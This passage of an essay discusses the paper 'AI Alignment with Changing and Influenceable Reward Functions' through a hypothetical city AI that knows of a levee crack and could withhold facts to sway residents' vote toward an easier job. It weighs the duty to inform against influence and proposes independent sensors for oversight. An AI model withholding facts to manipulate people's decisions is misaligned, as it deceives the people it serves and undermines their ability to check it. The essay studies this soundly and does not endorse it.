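Both sides would object to an AI that chose which facts to share in order to get the easy job, and both could probably accept a report from the clerk. They disagree about which vote is the residents' own, and measuring persuasion cannot settle that. If the residents' own vote is the one they would cast with what they know without the AI, informing them is an interference that needs justification, but if it is the one they would cast knowing what the AI knows, the AI needs a justification for staying silent.

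They may also disagree about the practical matter of whether anyone could find out what the AI had left out. If the city's engineers can inspect the levee themselves, the AI's silence does little harm, so the strict rule has little downside. But residents need the AI's report most, and are least able to check it, when only the AI has sensors. The city should therefore buy some sensors of its own before it debates the AI's duties.

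It could also ask residents, before the AI starts work, what they would want to be told. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that its model cannot directly express a wish about being influenced. But people have such wishes, and a resident who would vote for roads without knowing about the crack might still want to be told about it.
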